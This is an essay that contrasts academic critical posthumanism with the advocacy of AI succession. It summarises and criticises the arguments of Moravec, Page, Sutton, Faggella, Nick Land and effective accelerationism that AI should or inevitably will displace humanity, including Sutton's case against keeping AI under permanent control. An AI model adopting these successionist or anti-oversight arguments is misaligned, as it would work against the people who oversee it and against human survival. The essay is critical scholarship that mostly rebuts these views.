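# Critical posthumanism, anti-anthropocentric theory and the replacement of humanity by AI

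## What "posthuman" means and what AI succession means

Posthumanism is a movement in philosophy and the humanities whose members deny that humans are separate from other beings or superior to them. It has developed since the 1980s through the work of writers such as Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles, Cary Wolfe and Rosi Braidotti. AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) systems as the dominant or only intelligent beings. Some technologists would welcome it, and they too deny that humans rank above everything else. Both groups also use the word "posthuman", so an outsider can easily mistake them for one group.

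Press coverage can add to the confusion. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Some guests were transhumanists, who in her account want technology to remake the species while keeping some version of humanity going. She calls others "posthumanists", people who want humans to give rise to descendants that leave humanity behind altogether.

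That definition is a poor guide to the academic books on the subject. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, Braidotti (2016) rejects the transhumanist project of enhancement because, in her view, it reduces a human being to a brain. She wants to understand people living now as bodies already mixed up with other organisms and with machines, and she does not propose a successor to humanity.

### Two ways to read one word

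Stefan Herbrechter's *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* attributes the confusion over "posthumanism" to the order in which a reader joins its parts, "post", "human" and "ism". A reader who joins "post" to "human" first will take posthumanism to be a discourse about the posthuman, a being that somehow follows the human. Cyborg films belong to this discourse. Joining "human" to "ism" first makes it a discourse that follows humanism, the tradition of thought. A critique of what Enlightenment philosophers meant by "Man" is posthumanist in this second sense, and its author need not expect any new being to appear.

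Herbrechter dismisses the popular story in which "we" used to be human, are now turning into cyborgs, and will eventually become technology or be replaced by it. He would call that transhumanism. He points out that "trans" means beyond and suggests an overcoming, while "post" is more ambiguous, as it is in "postmodern". He and his colleagues in the Critical Posthumanism Network add "critical" to "posthumanism" to mark the difference. They continue to question what humanists meant by the human, but they do not want to supersede human beings.

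Herbrechter concedes in *Preface*, an introduction to critical posthumanism, that nobody has made clear whether the "post" means the end of humanism or the end of the human. Braidotti also uses "posthuman" in a political sense that fits neither reading neatly. Slaves, women and colonised peoples have at various times not counted as fully human. As Herbrechter explains her point, someone whom humanists never accepted as fully human may already be posthuman, with no technology involved. He calls the result a "conceptual mess", which seems fair.

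### What the critics are against

Samuel defines humanism sympathetically, as the replacement of the medieval belief that people need God to rescue them with the belief that people can, and must, flourish through their own efforts. Posthumanists criticize a narrower tradition, which treats a rational, autonomous human being as the source and measure of value. Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) traces this figure from Protagoras, the Greek philosopher who called man the measure of all things, to Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the drawing of a well-proportioned male body inside a circle and a square. One example of a humanist argument is that every adult should have a vote because every adult can reason and choose. Many of humanism's critics would want to keep its conclusion.

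Anthropocentrism means treating humans as the centre of value, or treating other things as if they matter only because humans can use them. A government that cleans up a river solely because people drink from it is acting anthropocentrically, even if the fish also benefit.

Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ in kind from all other beings and therefore rank above them. An exceptionalist might hold that no chimpanzee could ever have a claim equal to a human's, because only humans have reason. A critic can accept the difference but reject the ranking. Exceptionalism is also separate from anthropocentrism, since a priest may believe that only humans have immortal souls and still think that a calf's pain matters for the calf's own sake.

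AI succession, unlike these three, is an event. If AI systems ran every government, army and large company, and people lived on whatever allowance those systems chose to pay, that would be succession even though nobody had died. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, that would be extinction without succession, since no machine would take over.

Successionism is the view that AI succession would be good, or that people should at least not resist it. One proponent is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training AI systems through rewards). According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he considers succession to AI "inevitable", accepts that the machines may "displace us from existence", and tells people not to resist. The prediction and the advice need separate support, because someone could agree that succession is inevitable and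 still try to delay it.

### Takeover, displacement and withdrawal

Succession could come about in very different ways, and a person who would accept one of them may be horrified by another.

In a violent takeover, AI systems seize control against human resistance and kill or subdue the people in their way. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, writes that some leading figures in AI are "pretty okay" with humanity being "subjugated, replaced, or wiped out". His headline is stronger, describing them as hoping for it. The quoted phrase includes subjugation, so it covers outcomes short of extinction, as the definition of succession does.

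AI could gradually displace humanity without an attack, as AI systems become better or cheaper than people at one task after another and people hand the tasks over. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the end point, where AI replaces humans "in everything from industry to politics to philosophy" and the question becomes what is left for humanity to do. Each step could be an ordinary decision, such as a firm replacing its accountants, a ministry letting a model draft its budget, or a party leader no longer overruling the software. Nobody would have to choose the overall outcome, and people may never have a chance to vote on it.

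In voluntary withdrawal, people stop having children, the last generation lives out its life, and AI systems carry on afterwards. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also recommends that people stop having children, but it does not propose that AI replace them, so its members are not successionists. Unlike a violent takeover, withdrawal requires no killing, so the objection to murder that is decisive against a takeover does not apply. An opponent has to explain why it would be bad for humanity to end if every living person consented.

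Real cases might be less clear. If machines had already displaced people from work and government, and those people then lost interest in raising children, it would be hard to say how voluntary their withdrawal was.

### How "Man" came under attack

The criticism of humanism that posthumanists inherited comes largely from France. After the Second World War the country's most famous philosophers, Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, were left-wing humanists. They connected the triumph of reason with the power of those who ruled in its name, but they still defended a universal idea of reason. According to Braidotti, their alliance with the Communist left lasted at least until the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Younger thinkers turned against the Communist parties and their hold on the interpretation of Marx. They also noticed that Marxism was itself humanist, since it still cast Man as the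 hero who moves history forward. By the late 1960s antihumanism had become this generation's rallying cry. Braidotti is well informed about this period but partisan, since she came of age in it and admits to being "none too fond of Humanism".

The most famous text of the period is Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things*, a history of the human sciences published in French in 1966. Its last sentence imagines man "erased, like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". Foucault was making a claim about knowledge, although the line could pass for a successionist slogan out of context.

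His argument starts from what he called an episteme, the underlying arrangement that determines what can count as knowledge in a given period. He held that European scholars in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries studied grammar and theories of value without needing "man" as an object of study. Around 1800 that arrangement gave way. Economics, biology and philology (the historical study of languages) appeared, and with them a new idea of man as a being who lives, works and speaks, and who is both the knower and the object of knowledge. The human sciences, such as psychology and sociology, developed around this idea.

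Foucault then looked at the fields he thought were undoing it. Psychoanalysts, ethnologists and linguists study rules and systems of which people are mostly unaware, and in his account they neither reach nor need a general concept of man. Borrowing a phrase from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, he said that these disciplines "dissolve man". He wrote that man would disappear if the arrangement of knowledge that produced him were to crumble, as the previous one had. A couple of pages before the end, he describes his thoughts on man's disappearance as questions that nobody can yet answer.

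Foucault called man an "invention of recent date", about a century and a half old. Homo sapiens is much older, so the face in the sand must represent a concept of man rather than the species. People who stopped using that concept would go on living.

Braidotti and others made this argument more political. Braidotti argues that the humanists' "Man" is supposed to represent everyone but is in fact masculine, white, urban, heterosexual, a speaker of a standard language and a full citizen. People who didn't match him ranked lower, and Europeans used that ranking to justify conquest. She quotes the critic Tony Davies: "All Humanisms, until now, have been imperial." But she also reports that many postcolonial writers, including Edward Said, kept humanism's basic premises. They held Europeans to account for colonial violence and wanted them to live up to humanism.

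None of this amounts to a wish for people to disappear, and Braidotti says so explicitly. The first example in *The Posthuman* is an eighteen-year-old Finn who shot eight people dead at his school in 2007 and then killed himself. He had posted a video in which he wore a T-shirt reading "Humanity is overrated". Braidotti insists that antihumanism must not be confused with this kind of misanthropy. She also calls talk of extinction "downright silly" when the population is nearing eight billion, but this point is weaker. A large population can still die out, and its size has no bearing on whether its disappearance would be a loss.

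### The critique of species hierarchy

The other line of criticism came from people who cared about animals and the natural world, and it did not depend on French philosophy. Peter Singer argued in 1975 that animal suffering deserves the same consideration as comparable human suffering. Ecofeminists such as Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva connected the exaltation of Man with the exploitation of nature. Singer and the ecofeminists objected to how humans treat everything else, and paid little attention to Foucault's question of whether "man" was a sound category.

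Braidotti, in *The Transversal (Post)Humanities in the 21st Century*, shows that a person can criticize humanism without criticizing anthropocentrism, and vice versa. She describes Foucault as an antihumanist who remained "perfectly anthropocentric". Singer and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum attacked the privileges of the human species but then reintroduced humanist values. Anyone who combines the two criticisms therefore needs to give a reason for doing so.

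Braidotti's reason is that the two hierarchies now work together. In *The Posthuman*, she cites figures from the early 2000s that put livestock subsidies in the European Union at 803 dollars per cow, when national income per head was 360 dollars in Bangladesh and 120 in Ethiopia. A critic of humanism will ask why some people count for so much less than others. A critic of anthropocentrism will object that the subsidy didn't benefit the cow, which was kept for milk and meat. Braidotti wants critics to make both objections together, against a single economy that trades in living things of every kind.

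She calls this meeting of the two criticisms a convergence and dates it to the period many scholars call the Anthropocene, in which human activity has become powerful enough to alter the whole planet. She writes that critics first challenged Man as a false picture of humanity and now also challenge him as *anthropos*, the representative of a dominant and generally violent species. Herbrechter gives a similar chronology, in which posthumanists first wrote about cyborgs and prostheses, then about digital technology and AI, and only recently put ecology and nonhuman life at the centre.

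The convergence of antihumanism and the critique of species hierarchy seems to describe accurately what scholars in the field have been writing, but the two ideas are in tension. A critic of species hierarchy naturally speaks of "humanity" as a single agent with one record of destruction. An antihumanist distrusts that word and will want to know which humans did the destroying; Herbrechter notes that only a minority of people may be responsible for climate change. Braidotti accepts this tension. She writes that the convergence is "never a harmonious synthesis", and she concedes something to each side with her slogan that "we" are in this together but are not one and the same.

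Technologists have picked up some of the same vocabulary. In 2015, Samuel recounts, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", a word the animal movement had made famous, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The critic Adam Kirsch thinks the two groups share more than vocabulary. His essay *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* describes a turn against human primacy among people who often want nothing to do with one another. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis of his book on the subject, summarises his thesis as a convergence between radical environmentalists and transhumanists. Herbrechter would object that critical posthumanists ask humans to take on more responsibility, and warn them against arguing themselves "out of the picture". But a writer's premises can have implications the writer does not intend. It remains an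 open question whether denying that humans have a special rank that entitles them to dominate other animals also takes away their grounds for refusing to make way for AI.

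## The case for AI successors: transhumanists, Nick Land and effective accelerationism

Technologists who would welcome AI succession usually pick a trait that makes a being matter, such as intelligence, consciousness or the capacity for valuable experience, and point out that machines may one day have more of it than people do. The British philosopher Nick Land reached a similar conclusion through French theory, without ranking people against machines. In his writing of the 1990s, people are raw material for a process that was never meant to benefit them. Effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that began in 2022, borrow from both lines of thought.

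### Moravec and the genetic takeover

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) already contains much of what successionists now say. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had helped design planetary rovers for NASA in the 1970s, according to Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity would be usurped by its "artificial progeny", but he denied that this would be oblivion.

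Moravec starts from the fact that humans inherit both genes and culture. People store culture in their nervous systems, in libraries and increasingly in computers. Culture still needs living people to maintain it, but machines do more of that work every year, and Moravec expected that they would eventually handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without it.

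Moravec calls this a genetic takeover, after the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of how life began. Cairns-Smith proposed that crystals in clay copied themselves, with variations, before there was any DNA. Some of them formed carbon molecules that helped with the copying. These molecules gradually took over the work until they no longer needed the clay, and all life on Earth descended from them. Moravec compares people to the clay and intelligent machines to the molecules that replaced it.

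The parallel makes succession look like something that has happened before and turned out well, but it can't show that people should give up their plans. The clay crystals had no plans and didn't mind what came after them, so replacing them could not have wronged anyone.

Moravec has other reasons for welcoming the takeover. He thinks death is wasteful because a person's genes survive in her relatives but much of what she worked to learn disappears. So he locates the value in the mind and regards the body as a poor container for it. N. Katherine Hayles later attacked this view because she doubts that a mind is information that can leave its body. At the end of the book, Moravec calls on humans to direct evolution, not just submit to it. He writes that natural selection is blind, but that humans have acquired "partial sight" and should use it to steer evolution towards minds that see further.

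Rejecting anthropocentrism allows Moravec to say that a culture could still be worth having after the last human had left it, but the rest of his case depends on his preference for minds that see further. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Leithauser took Moravec to be redrawing the tree of life, with empires of organic and inorganic life as its main branches. The two empires could presumably exist side by side, so it is a further claim that one should give way to the other.

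### Page and Sutton

Larry Page argued with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and the physicist Max Tegmark later described the argument in a book. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The quotation relies on one guest's memory, so its exact wording should be treated with caution. The charge of speciesism does not show that this step would be natural or that it would be desirable, which are separate claims.

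If the charge succeeds, it shows that a digital mind should not count for less merely because it belongs to no biological species. The digital mind would then be entitled to consideration, but even under Singer's principle that comparable interests deserve equal weight, a more intelligent being has no right to replace a less intelligent one. To conclude that digital life should take over, Page must also claim that it would be better than human life, or that cosmic evolution is heading somewhere good.

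Richard Sutton has made the case at greater length, beginning with a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that some form of succession is inevitable. First, nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can impose a single decision about AI. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop once machines reach the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will run the world.

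The last step is the weakest. Intelligence explains why humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest people don't generally end up in charge of human societies, where wealth, armies, laws and popularity also matter. All four steps are predictions, so they don't establish whether the result would be good.

Sutton makes his moral case by comparing AI systems to slaves and to children. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. His argument has some merit, because if an AI system really had purposes and experiences of its own, permanent control over it would need a justification. Having built the system would be a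 poor one, just as having created a child would be a poor justification for parents to control it permanently.

But parents who let go of a grown child do not thereby agree to be killed by it. When the interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That was a weak answer. Most people who object to being wiped out do so because they want to go on living and want their children to live too, not because they think human DNA is sacred.

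Sutton's political views also point away from replacement. In the abstract for a talk called *The future of AI*, he compares the politics of AI with the politics of people and recommends "decentralized cooperation", which needs at least two parties, over central control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports him saying that AI is not alien, because it continues an old effort to understand the human mind. He also told that audience that philosophy is only a hobby for him, so his remarks may not amount to a finished theory.

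### Faggella's torch

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, has turned the idea of an AI successor into something like a programme. He defines a worthy successor as a being that would surpass the whole human race in capability, intelligence, staying power "and (subsequently) moral value", as quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. About a hundred people attended a symposium he held in June 2025 at a 30-million-dollar mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025).

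The symposium that Sigal Samuel attended for Vox took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. The organisers invited her on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that advise the US government on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

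In his keynote, Faggella compared humanity to a torch. The flame is consciousness, by which he means the capacity for experience and moral value, and he thinks it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans carry it now, but in his view they may not be the best ones to do so. An AI might take it much further and experience bliss that no human could imagine, which he sees as a reason to hand it over.

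Faggella uses the rejection of anthropocentrism to separate the flame, which is what he values, from the torch, the species that carries it. He mocks the idea of tying all moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" or to opposable thumbs. This is hard to dispute, because nobody thinks thumbs make a person matter. But he introduces a new ranking when he says that more consciousness, spread more widely, is better, and that whoever can provide it should take over.

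Even someone who accepts that ranking could object to the metaphor, because a flame can light a second torch while the first keeps burning. If consciousness is so precious, Faggella has given a reason to create more of it, perhaps in machines, but he still needs a reason to let its existing carriers die. He could say that people would use up resources or hold the machines back. That would be a claim about scarcity, and he would have to address whether people and machines could share before arguing for replacement. The metaphor also leaves out that people, unlike torches, care whether they survive.

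The metaphor and the definition are also in tension. In the definition, moral value comes "subsequently", as though it followed from capability and staying power. But an AI could surpass everyone at science, war and survival yet experience nothing. By the standard of the torch speech, a universe full of such machines would be dark. Faggella evidently sees some danger of this kind. When he talked with the writer Robert Wright in January 2026, the topics Wright (2026) lists included whether it matters if AI is sentient and which succession scenarios to avoid.

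Scott Alexander sets out more explicit conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?* on Astral Codex Ten. He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and if they had art and curiosity of their own. He expects some of this to come almost automatically, since even a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to make them better. Music might not come automatically, and he isn't sure about consciousness. Anyone who ranks beings by their inner lives needs to know whether AIs are conscious before recommending succession, because replacing humans with machines that aren't would destroy what they value.

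*Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* makes a blunter objection, which is that people such as Faggella call humanity an expendable stepping-stone yet assume that intelligent, conscious beings have an important place in the grand scheme of things. They could reply that consciousness matters and humans are merely one case of it, so this isn't quite a contradiction. But they still need to explain why, if consciousness matters so much, the eight billion conscious humans already alive matter so little.

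*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for why these ideas attract people who build AI. Someone who works on AI and believes it could end humanity is under strain, and will be drawn to any story in which the work is heroic and in line with the course of history, and the future turns out well. Successionism provides such a story. That may explain why it spreads at some AI companies, but an idea that comforts its believers can still be true, so the arguments for it need to be answered on their merits.

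### Transhumanists who want to be there

On a hotel balcony after the New York symposium, Samuel found that the guests disagreed about what should happen to people. A biologist was excited about merging humans with AI and wanted AI to design the merger, then control its own evolution "off the leash". He accepted that only a select group of humans would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought no humans needed to make it through. He believed the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI systems had learned from human text, and he was okay with that "on the cosmic level".

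These people disagree about what would have to survive for humanity to have survived. Ordinary transhumanists want long lives and better minds, and those who hope for uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, want to wake up in the machine themselves. For the biologist, it is enough that a changed lineage survives, even if most individuals are left behind, and the researcher would accept a trace of human writing in the training data. Only the transhumanists who want to be there themselves, or want their families to be, are clearly asking for humans to continue.

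Moravec left the matter open. In a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, thirty years before Faggella's symposia, he said that, "depending on your point of view", humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or would have transformed itself into something new. But which description is true matters a great deal to the people involved. A woman who wakes up after an operation with a better memory has changed, but if she dies and a machine finishes her work, calling this a transformation makes no difference to her.

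Some transhumanists may move from one position to the other without meaning to. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* questions the word "us" in the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that "trillions of years lie ahead of us". Human bodies need oxygen, water and food, so they can't travel to other galaxies, and human minds can feel and understand only so much. Anyone who wants all of that future has to keep changing the humans who would live in it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a related point about ageing in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*. He argued that curing individual diseases would not be enough, because human genetic systems are not built for very long-term maintenance. Once enough of a person's parts have been replaced, it becomes hard to say who has survived.

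Adam Kirsch's claim that transhumanists and radical environmentalists have converged also looks least convincing here. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of books by Kirsch and Adam Becker, Ćirković (2026) calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. That objection seems right for transhumanists who want more life for the people now living, but it is harder to defend in the case of the researcher on the balcony.

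### Land and the machine called capital

In the spring of 1994, Nick Land gave a talk called "Meltdown" to a group of academics, artists, hackers and DJs at the University of Warwick. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a profile of Land, describes a young philosophy teacher with a cult following, who in 1996 lay on a conference floor reciting cut-up poetry in what one listener called a "demon voice". "Meltdown" and *Machinic Desire*, which Land wrote in 1993, are now in his collection *Fanged Noumena*. Both contain an argument, though no paraphrase preserves the effect of their mix of philosophy and cyberpunk fiction.

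Its starting point is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Psychoanalysts generally thought that a person desires what he lacks, and that this lack goes back to his mother and father. 421's *Nick Land* explains that Deleuze and Guattari instead treated desire as production, a flow that connects one thing to another. They call the connected things machines, whether organs, objects or codes. An infant's mouth at the breast is a machine, and so is a factory. Desire doesn't have to belong to anyone, and persons are a later product of these connections.

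Land likes Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* because it removes the human subject from the centre. Immanuel Kant had described a rational subject who gives the moral law to itself. In Land's reading, an impersonal "machinic unconscious" replaces this subject, and automatic processes replace its laws. Braidotti also draws on Deleuze, but to defend living bodies and their ties to one another.

Land then adds cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it switches the heating off and the temperature returns to where it was. Sigmund Freud thought the mind worked similarly, since its pleasure principle tends to reduce stimulation. With positive feedback, each change makes the next one larger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum becomes a shriek. Land favours positive feedback. He regards organisms,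 families and governments as negative-feedback systems and groups them under the name "Human Security System".

Land thinks capital is the greatest positive feedback process on Earth. A firm makes a profit, buys better machines, makes a larger profit and buys more machines. Land denies that personal greed drives this. A man trying to double his ten billion dollars already has everything he could want, so Land sees him as a component that keeps the circuit running. He writes that even such people are disappearing as trading becomes automatic and ownership becomes so dispersed that it hardly means anything.

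Land also takes from Deleuze and Guattari the idea of deterritorialisation, the loosening of something from the place or custom that held it. For example, peasants lose their land and become workers whom anyone can hire, while wealth turns into money that can buy any kind of labour. Land extends the process to human beings themselves. He argues that because employers treat machines as a substitute for wages, capital keeps breaking human work into smaller pieces and passing them to machines. In his view, capital still has human features only because it is underdeveloped, and "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag."

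For Land, the end product of capitalism is artificial intelligence. Markets already process information that no trader understands, and in "Meltdown" they "learn to manufacture intelligence". Land concludes that what people call the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In his account, this AI has no body yet, so it must build itself from the money, skills and appetites of its human enemies. He thinks that humans are being drawn towards an AI that already exists in the future, rather than one that will simply arrive one day in a laboratory.

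Epoch Magazine points out how much ordinary thinking Land has to overturn to say this, starting with the assumption that causes come before their effects. On a milder reading, when a process reinforces itself, an observer who knows how it ends may feel that the ending was pulling it along. This reading keeps Land's forecast without requiring the future to cause the past. But it also means the outcome no longer seems inevitable, because people can interrupt a self-reinforcing process.

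Land knew Moravec's work. "Machinic Desire" quotes the passage about clay crystals and the molecules that outgrew them, and it describes capital as guiding living things towards a "post-carbon" takeover. Moravec wrote about this succession with parental pride, as children inheriting the family business, but Land sees it as an infection.

Land also goes further than his French sources. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, or for people to go still further with the market and, in Nietzsche's phrase, "accelerate the process". They suggested the second path only tentatively, with a "perhaps", but Land turns it into a doctrine. He wants "ever more uninhibited marketization", calls this the opposite of socialist regulation, and dismisses the left as nostalgic.

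Unlike Faggella, Land doesn't need to show that AI will be happier or wiser than people. His argument rests almost entirely on rejecting anthropocentrism, which leaves no position from which anyone could object. He finds the old question "Do we want capitalism?" naive because he thinks capital shapes what people want. He writes in "Meltdown" that one would have to be insulated from an infection to judge it from outside.

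Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written a book on Land, writes that Land nevertheless finds the vision joyous. In the same passage, which Mind Matters (2026) quotes, Lê says that Land is committed to knowing reality absolutely and not to human betterment, and that all people can contribute is to "get out of the way". This makes Land a successionist, though an odd one. Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) also distinguishes him from the terrorists and technology enthusiasts who use accelerationism as a weapon for their own ends.

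Land's later writing is calmer but no more hopeful about human control. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argues that modern societies are losing the time to decide anything. Events speed up, institutions can't keep pace, and by the time people start discussing the problem, any action would take too long. He compares this to brake failure. Matthew d'Ancona summarises Land's long-held belief as "capitalism is AI". He reports that Land now appears on American podcasts and that public debate about AI has made his ideas more consequential.

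"Meltdown" lists dates at which culture passes through "compression thresholds": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before it, from 256 years down to one, so the series can never get beyond 2012. The next line is Land's most famous: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The prediction failed, since some seven billion people were still alive after 2012. Admirers can call the essay a kind of fiction, but then they shouldn't cite Land as a forecaster.

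e-flux's *Escape Velocities* contains a different complaint, that capital has delivered slightly better gadgets and a stagnant culture instead of the shocks Land promised, and that technology has become more devoted to the individual consumer. The remark about gadgets looks dated after the recent progress in AI. The remark about consumers has aged better, since people still own the companies that build AI and still pay for it because they want something done. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's idea of capital, grants that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but finds contradictions that give reason to doubt his claim that capital has broken away from human subjects. A market in which nobody wanted anything would have no prices. Land would answer that machines could do the wanting, and perhaps one day they could, but he has not shown that they will.

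### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has a more cheerful tone. Its founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes online as Beff Jezos. In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points in which they try to derive a philosophy from physics.

Verdon and his co-author begin with dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis associated with the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter from outside, the matter may rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and gives it off as heat. They take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things do this, and they do more of it by multiplying. Intelligence helps them find new sources of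 energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever of them is most useful to civilisation. They credit Land in a footnote with emphasising this last point.

Their case against regulation is more conventional. A regulator sees only part of a complex economy and must use models simple enough for a human to follow, so its interventions will often go wrong. They also cite Fisher's theorem from genetics, which says that average fitness in a population rises faster when fitness varies more, and conclude that societies should let many experiments run. Many economists who reject successionism would agree about the limits of planners. But the argument supports letting people try things out, with success measured by usefulness to civilisation, and gives no reason for people to make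 way for AI.

E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the material that living minds are made of. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so according to the e/acc notes, consciousness will have to move into non-biological materials to reach the stars. The notes call it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist on transhumanism as the only moral path, and predict that people will look back on that view as they now look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Verdon describes himself in the notes as a post-humanist, which in his case means someone who expects minds to leave biology behind.

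The authors dismiss the worry about unconscious machines, writing that nobody needs to be concerned because conscious forms of intelligence will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over "zombie" ones. They give no evidence for this, and it is hard to imagine what the evidence would be while researchers disagree about what consciousness is. If unconscious systems turned out to be the better competitors, a policy of letting the best competitor win would end in a universe that nobody experiences.

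Verdon and Land agree that capitalism is a kind of intelligence and that trying to slow it is futile or harmful. Verdon, however, wants civilisation to grow and sees himself as helping it. In 1994, Land wanted it to melt and looked forward to the "dissolution of the biosphere into the technosphere". Verdon's notes also give people a purpose, however loosely he means it, which is to follow the "will of the universe". Land thought it was confused to appeal to any standard outside the process. Verdon's version is easier to raise money for. According to a May 2026 Vox article, the investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has invested in Verdon's computer company. The article also reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more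 intelligent systems.

The physics needs more care than the notes give it. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes, the movement depends on the idea that a simple principle of thermodynamics favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. The notes trace this principle to results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In one common form, Crooks's result compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

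P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run in reverse, which is why eggs break and do not reassemble. The formula compares a process with its own reverse, not with a different process. Which of two different processes happens also depends on the starting conditions and on how quickly each can get going. Even if the universe did favour rapid production of entropy, it wouldn't obviously favour intelligence, since a wildfire turns free energy into waste heat much faster than the forest did.

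### From what happens to what is good

Even if the physics were right, it would not settle what people should do. A reader who commented under the notes told a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. He says it is the will of the universe that she die and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body nourish younger living things, then spends the rest of the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. His explanation may be true, but her family would still be right to find a doctor who will treat her.

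David Hume complained about this mistake in 1740, when he wrote that writers on morality pass from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. The claim that the universe favours more intelligent systems implies nothing about what anyone should do, unless we add the premise that people should promote whatever the universe favours. That premise makes the argument valid, but it needs its own defence, and the example of the doctor's patient is a good reason to reject it.

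Sutton makes the same leap. His abstract presents AI as something the universe was bound to produce eventually, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability isn't a reason to embrace something, since everyone's death is inevitable too. Page's phrase "natural and desirable" also leaves out why something natural would be desirable. The objection applies less to Moravec, because he asks people to choose where evolution goes, but he still has to defend the goal he chose.

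A defender of e/acc might reply that nobody can fight the universe and win, but this changes the subject from what is good to what is possible. And if thermodynamics guaranteed the outcome, there would be no need for a movement to accelerate it, or for the notes to warn against regulators. Anything regulators did, even banning advanced AI for centuries, would also be consistent with the laws of physics, so the universe's "will" gives no reason to take one side over the other.

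The notes contain a better reply, which is that human intelligence would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had feared the species that branched off from it. Readers who are glad to exist have some reason to be glad that no ancestor stood in the way. But being glad of an outcome doesn't oblige anyone to repeat the process that led to it. Many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together, and that doesn't oblige them to start a war. Besides, a branching species does not have to eliminate the one it came from.

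The remaining claim is that consciousness and intelligence are good and that more of them would be better. This is a serious claim, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. An e/acc supporter who relies on it is making Faggella's argument with a forecast added, and has to answer the same questions about whether the machines would be conscious and why people already alive should count for so little.

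Land can escape the objection because he does not have to say that capital's victory is good, but then he has no reason to recommend it. If no standard outside the process is valid, a person who obstructs it has made no mistake, and "get out of the way" expresses only Land's preference.

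## Critical posthumanism: rejecting humanism without replacing humans

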